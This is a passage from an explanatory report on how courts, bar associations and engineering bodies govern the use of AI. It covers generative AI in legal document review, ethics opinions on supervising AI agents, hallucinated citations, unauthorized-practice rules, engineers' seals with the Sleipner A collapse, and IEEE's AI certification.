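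In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a proposed class action in northern California, LinkedIn used aiR for these final decisions while people checked samples from each category. In mid-2026 a federal magistrate judge treated the product as a form of TAR and let LinkedIn continue using it. Peck, now at the law firm DLA Piper, calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI in this role. But the plaintiffs had not objected to LinkedIn's use of AI, so the judge did not have to decide whether the tool was accurate enough. The order also sets no precedent (ComplexDiscovery, *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*).

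The plaintiffs wanted LinkedIn's measurements, including its estimates of elusion and its error rates. The judge refused because they had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced. Courts apply this rule to keep lawsuits from turning into disputes about the search itself, which can cost more than they are worth. But the rule is hard for the other side to meet, because only LinkedIn could examine the discarded documents. Even the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study, who had access to the entire database, did not notice that their searches had missed four-fifths of the relevant material.

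Keyword searches also remain a weak point. LinkedIn first ran 25 search strings and gave aiR only the documents that matched, leaving a target population of 204,444. The judge allowed this because the system would otherwise have had to process several terabytes, and the plaintiffs had not shown that the strings were too narrow, but ordered the two sides to discuss whether the strings were adequate. If such a filter kept 60% of the relevant documents and the AI then found 90% of those, overall recall would be 54%. Sampling the documents the AI rejected would not reveal the 40% lost to the filter. Filters meant to narrow a collection are usually broader than the searches Blair and Maron tested, but a party can find out how many relevant documents they remove only by sampling what they exclude.

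Two other orders from the same district that July went further. In *FTC v. Uber*, a judge ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked as not relevant, after the Federal Trade Commission objected to the scope of what it was receiving. In *James v. Cerebras*, the order required logs of prompt changes, a sample of the discarded documents at 95% confidence, and an elusion rate (the share of discarded documents that are in fact relevant) of no more than 3%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). The parties had negotiated those terms, which puzzled the lawyer and podcaster Kelly Twigger, who would "never agree to any of this".

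The 3% limit allows low recall. The company in the earlier example could meet it while missing 14,400 documents, which would put its recall at 56%. If less than 3% of a collection is relevant, a party could discard everything and still pass. In Blair and Maron's database, most requests matched less than 2% of the documents, although all the requests in a lawsuit together would usually cover more. A minimum for recall would be a better safeguard than a limit on elusion alone.

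Language models can be tested with the same measurements as older software, but a requesting party may not see the results unless it negotiates for them or finds a specific fault. Law360's *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools* advises parties who want the results to write that requirement into their agreement before discovery begins.

Early accuracy figures are good. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026) compared aiR's decisions with those of human reviewers and found 89% recall and 85% precision, with more mixed results when the tool sorted documents by legal issue. These figures measure agreement with human reviewers, who make mistakes, so they are not directly comparable with the TREC scores, for which a senior lawyer settled the disputed labels.

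The Sedona Conference has moved more slowly this time. It called for volunteers to consider AI in discovery (The Sedona Conference, 2023), and a drafting team on AI and machine learning was still giving progress updates at its April 2025 meeting (The Sedona Conference, 2025). That June its Canadian group presented a primer on AI in legal practice. At an April 2026 meeting, a panel was due to discuss whether existing rules were adequate for generative AI and where guidance was missing, according to Troutman's *Generative AI in Discovery* (2026). Sedona does not appear to have published a commentary on using language models to review documents, and the blogger Doug Austin had listed no coverage of one by then.

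## Bar associations and generative AI

While the Sedona Conference was still drafting guidance on language models in discovery, American bar associations were deciding whether lawyers may use generative AI, software that writes new text in response to a prompt, for legal work in general. They have allowed it on conditions, nearly all of which concern what the lawyer does with the software rather than how well it works.

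In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented, known as hallucinations. The following January the Florida Bar (2024) published an opinion that allowed lawyers to use generative AI if they protected clients' confidences, did accurate work and billed properly. That July the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, which became the main national reference.

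### Old duties, new software

The ABA's ethics committee worked out what each of lawyers' existing duties requires of someone using generative AI, without writing new rules.

Under the duty of competence, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and they must check its output. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. The committee gave the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts. If the lawyer has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller batch of contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer may not need to read the whole set.

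Confidentiality is a problem because some tools learn from what users type, so one client's secrets could appear in an answer to someone else. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting confidential information into such a tool, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. The duty of candour requires lawyers to correct any false statement they have made to a court, including any written by AI. Partners and managers must also set policies on AI and train their staff.

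The committee advises that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend, including time spent checking the AI's work. They generally can't charge a client for learning to use a tool they will also use for other clients.

Opinion 512 binds nobody until a state acts on it, because adopting the ABA's model rules doesn't commit a state to the committee's interpretations of them. A state's supreme court can write those interpretations into its own rules, or a disciplinary agency can cite them as persuasive. Judges do read the opinion. *Materials Packet*, by Browning and Brescia, lists it first among the readings for a federal court's conference.

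State bar opinions can have just as little force. Grievance committees can't base a case on Florida's opinion, according to RumbergerKirk's *The Florida Bar Provides Guidance on Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

### California's court asks for more

At first, most bar associations wanted to keep their advice flexible. The New York City Bar's ethics committee argued in 2024 that lawyers needed "guardrails and not hard-and-fast restrictions", according to the NY Daily Record (2024).

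To make the state bar's 2023 guidance firmer, California's Supreme Court directed the bar in August 2025 to consider moving the guidance's principles into the comments on the rules of conduct. The court also asked about agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little or no human involvement. An agent might revise a court document several times or handle a new client's first inquiry.

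The State Bar of California responded first with new guidance, which its ethics committee set out in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (2026) and its trustees approved in May. Under the guidance, lawyers must supervise an AI agent more closely the more freedom it has. They must not let an agent file documents or communicate with a court on its own, or send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. Agents may help with legal determinations and advice, but only under "meaningful attorney supervision". Lawyers must also reassess their tools from time to time, because updates can change how the tools behave.

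If a lawyer must review each step closely, much of the reason for using an agent could disappear. An agent that works unattended saves time because nobody has to watch it, just as SEDASYS would have saved money by doing without an anesthesiologist. The guidance leaves lawyers to decide how much supervision is meaningful, and a busy lawyer has a strong incentive to settle for a quick look.

In 2023 the bar told lawyers to anonymise client information before typing it into an AI tool. Its 2026 guidance is looser in this respect, dropping that instruction and allowing clients to consent to the use of tools that carry material risks to confidentiality. Many firms now use products with contractual data protections, and removing every identifying detail from a contract or witness statement can make the output useless.

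The proposed changes to the rules have moved more slowly. The committee released its first draft for comment in March 2026. LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) took its headline from the strictest part of that draft. By June the committee had revised three of the six proposals, as the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes:

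| Rule | What the proposed comment would add |
|---|---|
| 1.1, competence | Use professional judgement about inputs and outputs, and verify authorities cited to clients or other parties |
| 1.4, communication | Keep considering, throughout a case, what to tell the client about AI |
| 1.6, confidentiality | Treat exposure of secrets to an AI tool as revealing them if it creates a substantial risk of misuse |
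| 3.3, candour | Verify that authorities cited to a court exist and are accurate |
| 5.1, managers | Make reasonable efforts to set internal policies on AI |
| 5.3, nonlawyer staff | Instruct and supervise staff in using technology, including AI |

The revised comment on competence requires lawyers to exercise judgement and, specifically, to verify citations. This is easier to follow and enforce than the earlier version, which amounted to a duty to verify everything.

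A second comment period closed on 6 August 2026. The amendments still need approval from the bar's trustees and then the Supreme Court, and neither appears to have adopted them by early December. If adopted, they would change only the comments, which under California's rules help lawyers interpret their duties but are not a basis for discipline.

The legislature moved faster. At the end of September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a group of AI laws, one of which limits the use of AI in legal practice, according to Law360's *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits*. Carolino (2026) reports in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* that the law firm Holland & Knight counts California among the first states to explicitly regulate lawyers' use of generative AI.

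### What agents may do elsewhere

Other bars disagree about which existing duty covers an agent. Oregon's 2026 opinion on agents that handle client intake relies on the rule about nonlawyer assistants. According to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), the opinion says the lawyer supervises the company providing the service rather than the agent itself. California's committee also places the duty to supervise agents under competence. Under Oregon's approach, the lawyer can question the company and enforce its contract, but even a lawyer who manages the company well could miss what the agent told a particular caller.

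The Alabama State Bar's opinion covers AI agents and creates no new duties, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing* reports that the bar encourages lawyers to use AI, rather than just permitting it, but warns them against inflated bills.

On 31 October 2026 the New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved the 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its 20 guidelines include one on "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act", listed among the duties of supervision. According to Katz's *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (2026), the association wants legal decisions to stay "in human hands". Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* notes that the guidelines don't amend New York's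 rules of conduct.

Florida's bar has proposed the strictest limits. Under a draft opinion that became public in early December, AI agents should never take depositions (the sworn questioning of witnesses before trial), negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. The drafters worry about how quickly agents' access to information can spread. In their example, a lawyer asks an agent to manage a calendar, and it assigns other agents to read the lawyer's email, record and transcribe meetings, and contact attendees. The draft also recommends telling clients when they are dealing with an AI program or when an agent is recording them.

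Robert (2026) reports in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* that the bar's ethics review committee was due to vote on the guidelines in the second week of December, and that the board of governors would likely hold a final vote in the spring. No vote had taken place by 5 December.

The ban on AI taking depositions is easy to defend for now, because a deposition usually can't be repeated and a badly phrased question can let a witness avoid answering. The case for banning AI from negotiation is less clear. In a dispute over a $900 deposit, a lawyer's fee may exceed the sum at stake, and a client might reasonably prefer an agent that bargains within limits the lawyer has set. Florida's absolute ban resembles the American College of Radiology's definition of a qualified end-user in that neither depends on how well the software performs.

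The New York City Bar has also become more cautious. In August 2026 one of its committees called for a national framework on AI in the ABA's model rules and concluded that AI can't replace a lawyer's judgement, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

### Checking without a standard

Courts have written the clearest binding requirements. Since June 2026, New York's state courts have let lawyers use AI to prepare filings without disclosing it, but lawyers must independently ensure that the filings contain no invented cases or statutes, according to the New York Unified Court System's *Effective June 1, 2026, the New York State Unified Court System Has* (2026). The State Bar of Wisconsin's *Ethics Watch* reports that under a new Florida rule, lawyers who sign a pleading are stating that they have verified the authorities it cites.

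Neither rule sets an acceptable error rate for the software, and neither do Opinion 512 or California's guidance and proposed comments. No title among New York's 20 guidelines refers to testing or an accuracy threshold, though two concern reliability and verification. A lawyer may therefore comply while using a very error-prone tool, provided the lawyer catches its mistakes.

The contract example in Opinion 512 comes closest to describing a test, but the committee gave no sample size. If a lawyer checks 20 summaries and finds no errors, the tool's true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. If the lawyer then relied on it for 1,000 contracts, 140 summaries might be wrong. Ruling out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 summaries without a mistake, which is a lot of reading but still much less than 1,000 contracts.

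The evidence behind the bar texts is also thin by medical standards. California's working group consulted outside experts, watched live demonstrations of agents, and reviewed developments in the technology and its risks. Its report to the trustees mentions news coverage of hallucinations and three disciplinary cases, but cites no measured error rate and describes no product test. Opinion 512 is based mainly on the rules of conduct. This is a normal way to interpret a legal duty, such as the duty not to lie to judges, which a committee can establish without an experiment. But it is a weaker basis for deciding how closely lawyers should check a particular tool or which tasks an agent should never do.

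In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial legal research tools and GPT-4, a general model with no legal database, on more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in about 17% of answers, Westlaw's AI research tool in about 33%, and GPT-4 in 43%. Some questions deliberately contained false assumptions, so the rates in everyday use may have been lower.

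In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, published a comparison of AI products with human lawyers. Three legal research products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The score combined an answer's accuracy, the quality of its sources and how usable it was. The two biggest American legal publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, did not take part. Models have improved a great deal since both tests, so neither gives a good estimate of how often current products make mistakes.

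Even a small error rate adds up over a long brief. If a tool invents one citation in 100 and the lawyer checks none, a brief with 30 citations has a 26% chance of containing at least one fake. At one in 1,000 the chance falls to 3%, but a firm that files 100 such briefs a year would still submit about three with a fake citation. Looking up a citation takes a minute or two, so for this kind of error the bars are right to demand that lawyers check every one, and an accuracy threshold would be a worse rule.

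Other errors are harder to catch this way. A tool may cite a real case but misread it, or miss a decision that would have won the argument. To find a missing case, the lawyer has to repeat the research, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary. A measured error rate would be much more useful here. Litigators already sample the documents that their review software rejects, and a bar could similarly recommend that a second lawyer redo a random selection of research questions without AI.

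### Invented cases keep reaching the courts

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations. By the end of 2025 it listed more than 600 from around the world, many involving people representing themselves. The count can't show how often AI hallucinates, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write and because it leaves out hallucinations that nobody noticed.

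Published guidance has not stopped lawyers from filing documents that contain AI hallucinations. In 2026 a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined the lawyer and referred the matter to the bar, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. Florida had been telling its lawyers for more than two years that they remained responsible for their work.

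Penalties vary widely. A Los Angeles judge ordered a lawyer for the insurer State Farm to pay $999.99 over several motions with invented cases and quotations. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* notes that one more cent would have required a report to the state bar. A judge on the bar's own court was less lenient and refused to send a lawyer accused of citing nonexistent cases to an alternative discipline programme, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program*.

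Lawyers also face malpractice claims, although a client usually has to prove that the mistake changed the result. Under the ABA's model rules, breaking a conduct rule can be evidence that a lawyer fell below the expected standard, so ethics guidance can matter in a lawsuit even if no disciplinary agency enforces it.

Opposing lawyers may be the best check, since they read a brief closely and gain from finding its faults. The Virginia State Bar is considering whether to make this a duty. Its *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) addresses whether competence and diligence require lawyers to spot false statements in an opponent's filing and alert the court, and when they must report the opponent for discipline. This can work only in contested litigation, because no opponent reviews a will or a letter of advice. Errors in those documents may go unnoticed for years.

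### The money in an hour saved

Bar guidance on AI also determines who keeps the savings. Suppose a lawyer who charges $400 an hour used to spend ten hours on a research memo, and now spends one hour prompting an AI tool and three hours checking its work. The bill falls from $4,000 to $1,600. The client saves $2,400, and the lawyer earns less unless other paying work fills the six free hours. Under California's guidance, the lawyer also pays for the subscription to a general-purpose tool, because it counts as overhead. If a tool is used on one client's case, the lawyer can charge that client for it at cost if the fee agreement provides for it.

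New York's state bar has also told lawyers not to bill for time that AI saved or for time spent learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. Such guidance goes against lawyers' financial interest, which counts in the bars' favour. But lawyers gave up less than this suggests, because the ABA had already told them in 1993 not to bill for hours they hadn't worked.

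A lawyer who charges a flat $4,000 for a memo can keep the whole saving from using AI. The ABA's committee warned that it may be unreasonable to charge the same flat fee once AI has made a task much faster. California's bar is more permissive and lets lawyers factor the time saved into competitive flat rates. If firms compete on price, clients will eventually get some of the saving, and lawyers will meanwhile have a reason to adopt tools that work.

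Lawyers who bill by the hour can also charge clients for the time they spend checking AI output, so a bar loses little by requiring more checking. The invented cases show that checking is necessary, but bars have little financial reason to find out when a tool has become good enough to need less of it.

Many bars also have a commercial connection to the technology. Dozens of state and local associations have given members free access to Fastcase, a legal research service, as a membership benefit. In 2023 Fastcase merged with vLex, which sells an AI research assistant called Vincent. A bar can therefore be negotiating with a company while its ethics committee writes advice about that company's type of product. There is no public evidence that such a deal changed an ethics opinion, and the opinions generally avoid recommending brands. But members may take a listed benefit as a sign that the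 bar has examined the product. The American Medical Association's deal with Sunbeam caused trouble by giving much the same impression. Bars could reduce the risk by publishing the terms of these deals and any testing they did beforehand.

### Software that advises the public

In the cases described so far, a licensed lawyer is responsible for the result. A tenant who asks a chatbot how to fight an eviction has no lawyer to check the answer. The company behind the chatbot may also be breaking the law, because every state prohibits providing legal services without a licence, known as the unauthorized practice of law.

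Each state defines the unauthorised practice of law differently. Most allow anyone to publish general legal information but reserve advice about a particular person's situation for lawyers. A printed guide to eviction is clearly information, but a chatbot that reads the tenant's lease, picks a defence and drafts the reply to the court looks much more like advice. Its maker may not learn whether it counts as advice until someone sues.

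In 1999, a federal judge in Texas stopped sales of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in legal forms. Within months, the state legislature exempted software from the ban on unauthorized practice of law if the software clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The exemption depends entirely on this warning, regardless of how accurate the program is. Lawmakers had form-filling programs in mind, and courts could disagree about whether a chatbot that responds to a user's own facts is similar enough to qualify.

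Colorado has taken another route with a non-prosecution policy. Under such a policy, officials leave the offence in place but announce in advance which conduct they won't pursue. They can act without waiting for the legislature and can change the policy if people get hurt. Because they can change it, a developer can't count on the policy lasting. It also may not stop a private lawsuit.

There are serious reasons to keep the restrictions. Legal mistakes can be impossible to undo. A tenant who misses a deadline of a few days can lose a home despite having a good defence. The people most likely to rely on a free chatbot are also the least able to tell when it is wrong, and they have no malpractice insurance to claim against. Confidentiality is also weaker. In *United States v. Heppner*, one of the rulings Browning and Brescia reprint, a federal judge ruled in 2026 that a defendant's exchanges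 with a public AI tool were not privileged. Florida's draft opinion would have lawyers warn clients about this.

The company DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. Under an order made final in 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and may not claim that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The commission used ordinary consumer-protection law, which applies to both lawyers and software companies, and asked for proof of performance, which the bar texts don't require.

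There is also a serious argument that the restrictions protect lawyers' income. Lawyers define the offence, their bars often help enforce it, and the ban keeps out cheaper competitors. Under Abbott's theory, we would expect a profession to defend that boundary in the name of safety. Evidence of harm has often been slight. In a 1981 survey of enforcement, the legal scholar Deborah Rhode found that only about 2% of matters came from customers' complaints and involved a specific injury. The survey is old and provides no evidence about chatbots, but it suggests that officials were mostly not responding to injured customers.

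Comparing chatbots with lawyers can also mislead, because many people will never get a lawyer's advice. The Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal money for legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans received no help or not enough help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. For them, the alternative to a chatbot is often a web search or leaving a lawsuit unanswered. The American Diabetes Association faced a similar choice over retinal screening, but it could cite a trial of the software. Makers of legal chatbots have rarely offered comparable evidence.

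New York's state bar has at least looked at what the public needs. The New York State Bar Association's *Report and Recommendations on Artificial Intelligence and Access to Justice in 2025* (2026) drew on a statewide survey and a public hearing, and the bar's delegates approved it in January. One of the bar's October guidelines covers both public-facing AI and unauthorized practice.

Some reformers want to replace the general ban with rules based on risk. In 2025 the National Center for State Courts, which advises state judiciaries, published a paper with the Thomson Reuters Institute urging states to modernise their definitions so that AI can help people who have no lawyer. Thomson Reuters sells legal AI and could gain from the change. IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver that sells no legal AI, also favours matching regulation to the risk of harm. The New York City Bar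 committee's proposed framework would affect public chatbots only indirectly, because the ABA's model rules govern lawyers and not software companies.

Utah has tried the risk-based approach. In 2020 its Supreme Court opened a "sandbox", a supervised programme in which approved companies could offer legal services that the usual rules forbid, including services delivered by software. Companies had to report data on their services and on complaints. The regulators looked for three kinds of harm: customers getting a poor legal result, failing to use their rights because of bad advice, and buying a service they didn't need. Complaints of harm were rare compared with the number of services provided.

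That record makes a blanket ban harder to justify, but complaints are a poor measure of legal quality. A tenant who never learns of a good defence has no reason to complain about the program that missed it. Independent lawyers could grade a random sample of a tool's answers, or a court could offer the tool to a randomly chosen half of its unrepresented tenants and compare how many in each half kept their homes. State supreme courts are well placed to order such a trial, since they generally control who may practise law and oversee the courts that would hold the results.

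## Engineers and the signature on computer-made designs

Bar associations expect lawyers to check what AI writes for them. The rule for licensed engineers is stricter, because they must have directed the work on a design as well as checked it before they sign. This rule dates from when junior staff made the drawings by hand, and engineering bodies have since applied it to drafting programs and AI.

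### The seal and responsible charge

Each American state licenses its own engineers, usually after an accredited degree, about four years of experience and two exams. A licensed engineer has a seal, which is a stamp with their name and licence number. Building departments generally won't accept plans for a large structure without a seal, which publicly identifies the engineer responsible for the design. Engineers who fail in their duties can face a reprimand, compulsory training, a fine, or suspension or loss of their licence, according to ASPE, the plumbing engineers' society. Britain has no general licence or seal for engineers and relies mostly on voluntary titles such as chartered engineer.

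An engineer may seal other people's work only after being in responsible charge of it, which means directly controlling and personally supervising it. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a voluntary body, explains in *Responsible Charge* that the engineer must take part from conception to completion, and that reviewing finished drawings is not enough. A finished drawing shows what the designers decided but not which loads they considered or which risks they overlooked. Engineers call signing without this involvement "plan-stamping". NSPE considers it unethical even when a public agency has made most of the design decisions and only wants an outside engineer to prepare and sign the drawings.

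Some engineering work does not require a seal. NSPE's *Professional Licensing Exemptions* counts 53 US states and territories that exempt some engineers from licensing. Many exempt manufacturers' employees, which is why no engineer has to seal the design of a car.

### From drafting software to Case 24-02

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on how the society's code applies to particular situations. In Case 90-6, about 35 years ago, it decided that engineers could seal documents made with computer-aided design if the engineers or people under their direction had prepared the documents. The board expected AI to come next, and warned that engineers might use software as "a crutch or substitute for judgement".

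Case 98-3 concerned a CD-ROM marketed as letting anyone design a construction project, such as a highway, by pointing and clicking. An engineer bought it and began offering design services in a field where they had no experience. The board found this unethical because the engineer had no way to tell whether the program's designs were any good.

The board turned to AI in Case 24-02, one of five new cases that NSPE's *PE Matters* (2025) announced that September. Engineer A is a competent environmental engineer whose mentor, who used to review Engineer A's drafts, has just retired. A client wants a report on a groundwater contaminant and a set of plans for changing the groundwater infrastructure at a site. Engineer A uses AI for both, including a newly released drafting tool that Engineer A has never used before.

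Engineer A checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client finds the report satisfactory, though it reads as if two people had written it. The plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require.

In NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the board found Engineer A's use of AI for the report partly ethical. Engineer A kept the text under their direction and control by reviewing it, but had put the client's information into an open AI system without permission and had left out technical citations. The board had no objection in principle to using AI for the plans, but found that Engineer A acted unethically by sealing them without having stayed in responsible charge.

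The board compared an AI tool to an intern. It said an engineer should set the guidelines and constraints before the work begins, then challenge the output and understand it before accepting it. It also said AI-generated technical work needs "at least the same level of scrutiny" as human work. This is sensible, but an intern can explain why they chose a dimension, and a supervisor learns over months which mistakes that intern tends to make. Engineer A had no such experience with the new drafting tool, so the plans probably needed more scrutiny than an intern's.

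The board was less clear about disclosure. It reasoned in its discussion that AI had shaped the documents so much that the code's rule on giving credit warranted telling the client. But it concluded that engineers had no obligation to disclose their use of AI unless the contract required it, and only advised them to consider doing so.

### What other engineering bodies advise

In July 2024, the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) adopted *Policy Statement 573* (ASCE, 2024), which accepts that AI can make civil engineering more efficient but states that AI "cannot be held accountable" and cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement. The policy cites no tests of AI tools. In March 2025, an article in the society's magazine (ASCE, 2025) warned that relying too much on AI could tempt engineers to take on work beyond their competence, as the engineer with the CD-ROM had done.

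Licensing boards have more power than these societies. One of them, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, advises that AI is a tool and that neither the state's licensing laws nor the board's rules directly ban it.

Other groups have focused on how firms should manage AI. NCSEA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Program* gives structural engineering firms a sample policy and a plan for adopting the technology in phases. The ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of the American engineering firms' trade association, examines the risks to the firm as a whole in *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026).

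NSPE has gone further than ASCE by arguing, in its position statement on AI, that anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees an AI system with a direct effect on public safety should meet the same standards as a licensed engineer. Few software developers hold an engineering licence, so the proposal would greatly extend the profession's reach, as Abbott's theory would predict. It would also fill a gap, because a licensing board can discipline an engineer who trusted a faulty design tool but usually has no power over the people who made it.

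### The loss of Sleipner A

These policies rely on a competent engineer to notice when software is wrong. In 1991 a team of experienced engineers in Norway failed to do so, and lost an offshore platform.

Sleipner A was to stand on a hollow concrete base on the seabed. The base had 24 cells, four of which extended upwards to form legs. That August the builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering the base into a fjord to test it before adding the deck. *Substructure Sinking May Delay Sleipner Gas* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) reported that water rushed into one of the legs and that the structure, worth about $194 million, sank within minutes. The impact registered 3.0 on the Richter scale. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF puts the total economic loss at about $700 million.

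The wall that broke was part of a tricell, a small triangular space where three of the round cells met. The tricells were open at the top and filled with seawater as the base went down, so the water pushed outwards on their walls. The designers had calculated the forces using finite-element analysis, which divides a structure into a mesh of small pieces, solves approximate equations for each and combines the results. A finer mesh is generally more accurate but takes more computing. The mesh around the tricells was too coarse, so the analysis understated the shear, the force that tends to slice through a wall near its supports, by 47%. The true force was almost twice what the designers had planned for.

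The designers also made a mistake with the steel, according to *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997). Because the calculated shear was so low, the wall that failed had no stirrups, the steel ties that hold concrete together against shear. The bars with T-shaped heads that ran through the wall were too short. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* estimates that the tricell could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the designers had continued the stirrups higher up the wall or made the bars half a metre longer.

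Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reported that the platform's owner had traced the loss to the design within about two months. Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that Norwegian Contractors reached the same conclusion in its own inquiry and confirmed the cause by testing eight full-scale sections.

Reviewers could easily have missed the error because the engineers designed the steel using forces from the same analysis, so anyone comparing the two would have found that they roughly matched. The company had also been building similar platforms since the 1970s, which may have made a fresh check seem unnecessary.

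A simple hand calculation could have exposed the problem. Suppose a wall spans four metres between its supports, with air on one side and 65 metres of water on the other. Water at that depth pushes on each square metre with a force of about 65 tonnes. A strip of wall one metre high therefore carries about 260 tonnes, and each support takes half, or 130 tonnes. If the software reports 70 tonnes, something is badly wrong. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06* (2016), an exercise based on the accident, similarly notes that an engineer can often predict from experience where the greatest forces will be.

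The fault lay in how the designers had modelled the structure, not in the program, which was widely used and could have given a good answer with a better mesh. According to SINTEF's account, a more careful analysis after the accident predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of 62 metres, and it broke at 65. The platform would not have been saved by a certificate for the software, or by the signature of an engineer who reviewed the design using only the software's figures.

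### Verification and validation

To avoid such errors, engineers who rely on simulation now check whether the computer has solved the equations correctly (verification) and whether those equations describe the real structure well enough for the decision at hand (validation).

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a guide to verification and validation of computer models for solid structures in 2006, and later one for medical devices that requires more evidence when a wrong answer could do more harm. NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation, publishes benchmark problems with known answers. Engineers can run these to check whether a program, and their own way of using it, gives the right result.

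A program that passes the benchmarks can still give a poor answer for a new structure if the mesh is too coarse. The standard remedy is to repeat the calculation with finer meshes. Suppose an engineer gets a shear force of 70 tonnes for the wall described above. Halving the size of the mesh pieces raises it by 30 tonnes to 100, and halving them again raises it by 15 to 115. If each further change is half the one before, the remaining changes will add up to 15 tonnes, which gives a final answer of 130. The engineer can estimate the error this way without knowing the true force. In its exercise, NAFEMS (2016) supplies a basic model of part of a tricell and asks engineers to refine the mesh in this way.

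To validate the model, engineers compare its predictions with measurements. Norwegian Contractors did this with full-scale sections, but only after the platform had sunk. Nobody can test a whole platform to destruction before building it, so engineers test parts and rely on physics to connect those results to the full structure.

Models that learn from examples fit this system poorly. For example, a neural network trained on thousands of past designs to predict the forces in a new one has no mesh to refine and does not solve the equations of structural mechanics. An engineer can confirm that the software runs the network as its makers intended, but this is almost no evidence that the predicted force is right.

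Engineers can validate the network, but validation covers less than it does for a conventional model. They can compare the network's predictions with designs it has not seen, and the results are informative if the next structure resembles those designs. The results are least relevant to unusual structures, where engineers most need help. Conventional models can also fail in new conditions, but their equations give engineers a reason to expect them to hold beyond the cases tested. Language models that write specifications add another difficulty because they may answer the same request differently on different days. ASME has set up a subcommittee on verification and validation for machine learning.

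An engineer can avoid part of this problem by checking the design instead of the AI. If an AI proposes a beam, conventional analysis can show whether the beam is strong enough, regardless of how the AI arrived at it. This is much easier than checking legal research, where finding what an AI missed can mean repeating the work. But an engineering analysis covers only the loads and failures that the engineer thinks to include. In Case 24-02, the client found that safety features were missing, which a stress calculation would not have revealed.

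### IEEE's certificate for AI systems

IEEE, the world's largest technical professional organisation, assesses the AI system itself. Its standards association runs CertifAIEd, which awards a mark to systems that meet its ethical criteria. The mark is a product seal, like the one in the American Medical Association's deal with Sunbeam, but IEEE requires an assessment before awarding it.

The programme has four sets of criteria: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Assessors first judge how risky a system is and which of these criteria matter for it. The applicant then compiles evidence in a document called a Case for Ethics. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *AI Ethics Certification*, an authorised certifier reviews this document independently.

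The first system to go through the process sorted customers' emails, more than 1,000 a day, into about 15 categories for an energy company owned by the City of Vienna. Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at the company's parent group, describes the assessment in the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics Applied to the City of Vienna*. Five experts rated how likely the system was to undermine each of 26 values, such as dignity and trust. They judged the risk low and asked for evidence on 43 accountability criteria. The applicant submitted 150 pages, including meeting minutes, screenshots and technical documents, and the experts responded to each criterion.

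The criteria included error analysis, but Schabus describes no test in which the experts ran the software on their own emails. The review is therefore closer to the American College of Radiology's planned accreditation, in which reviewers examine how well an organisation manages its AI, than to a clinical trial. That may be enough for an email sorter, because a person still reads every message, but it would be weak evidence for software that designs bridges. IEEE and three European partners have since written a broader specification, which the IEEE Standards Association announced in November 2024. It adds technical robustness and safety, and it grades systems, whereas a traditional assessment would only pass or fail them.

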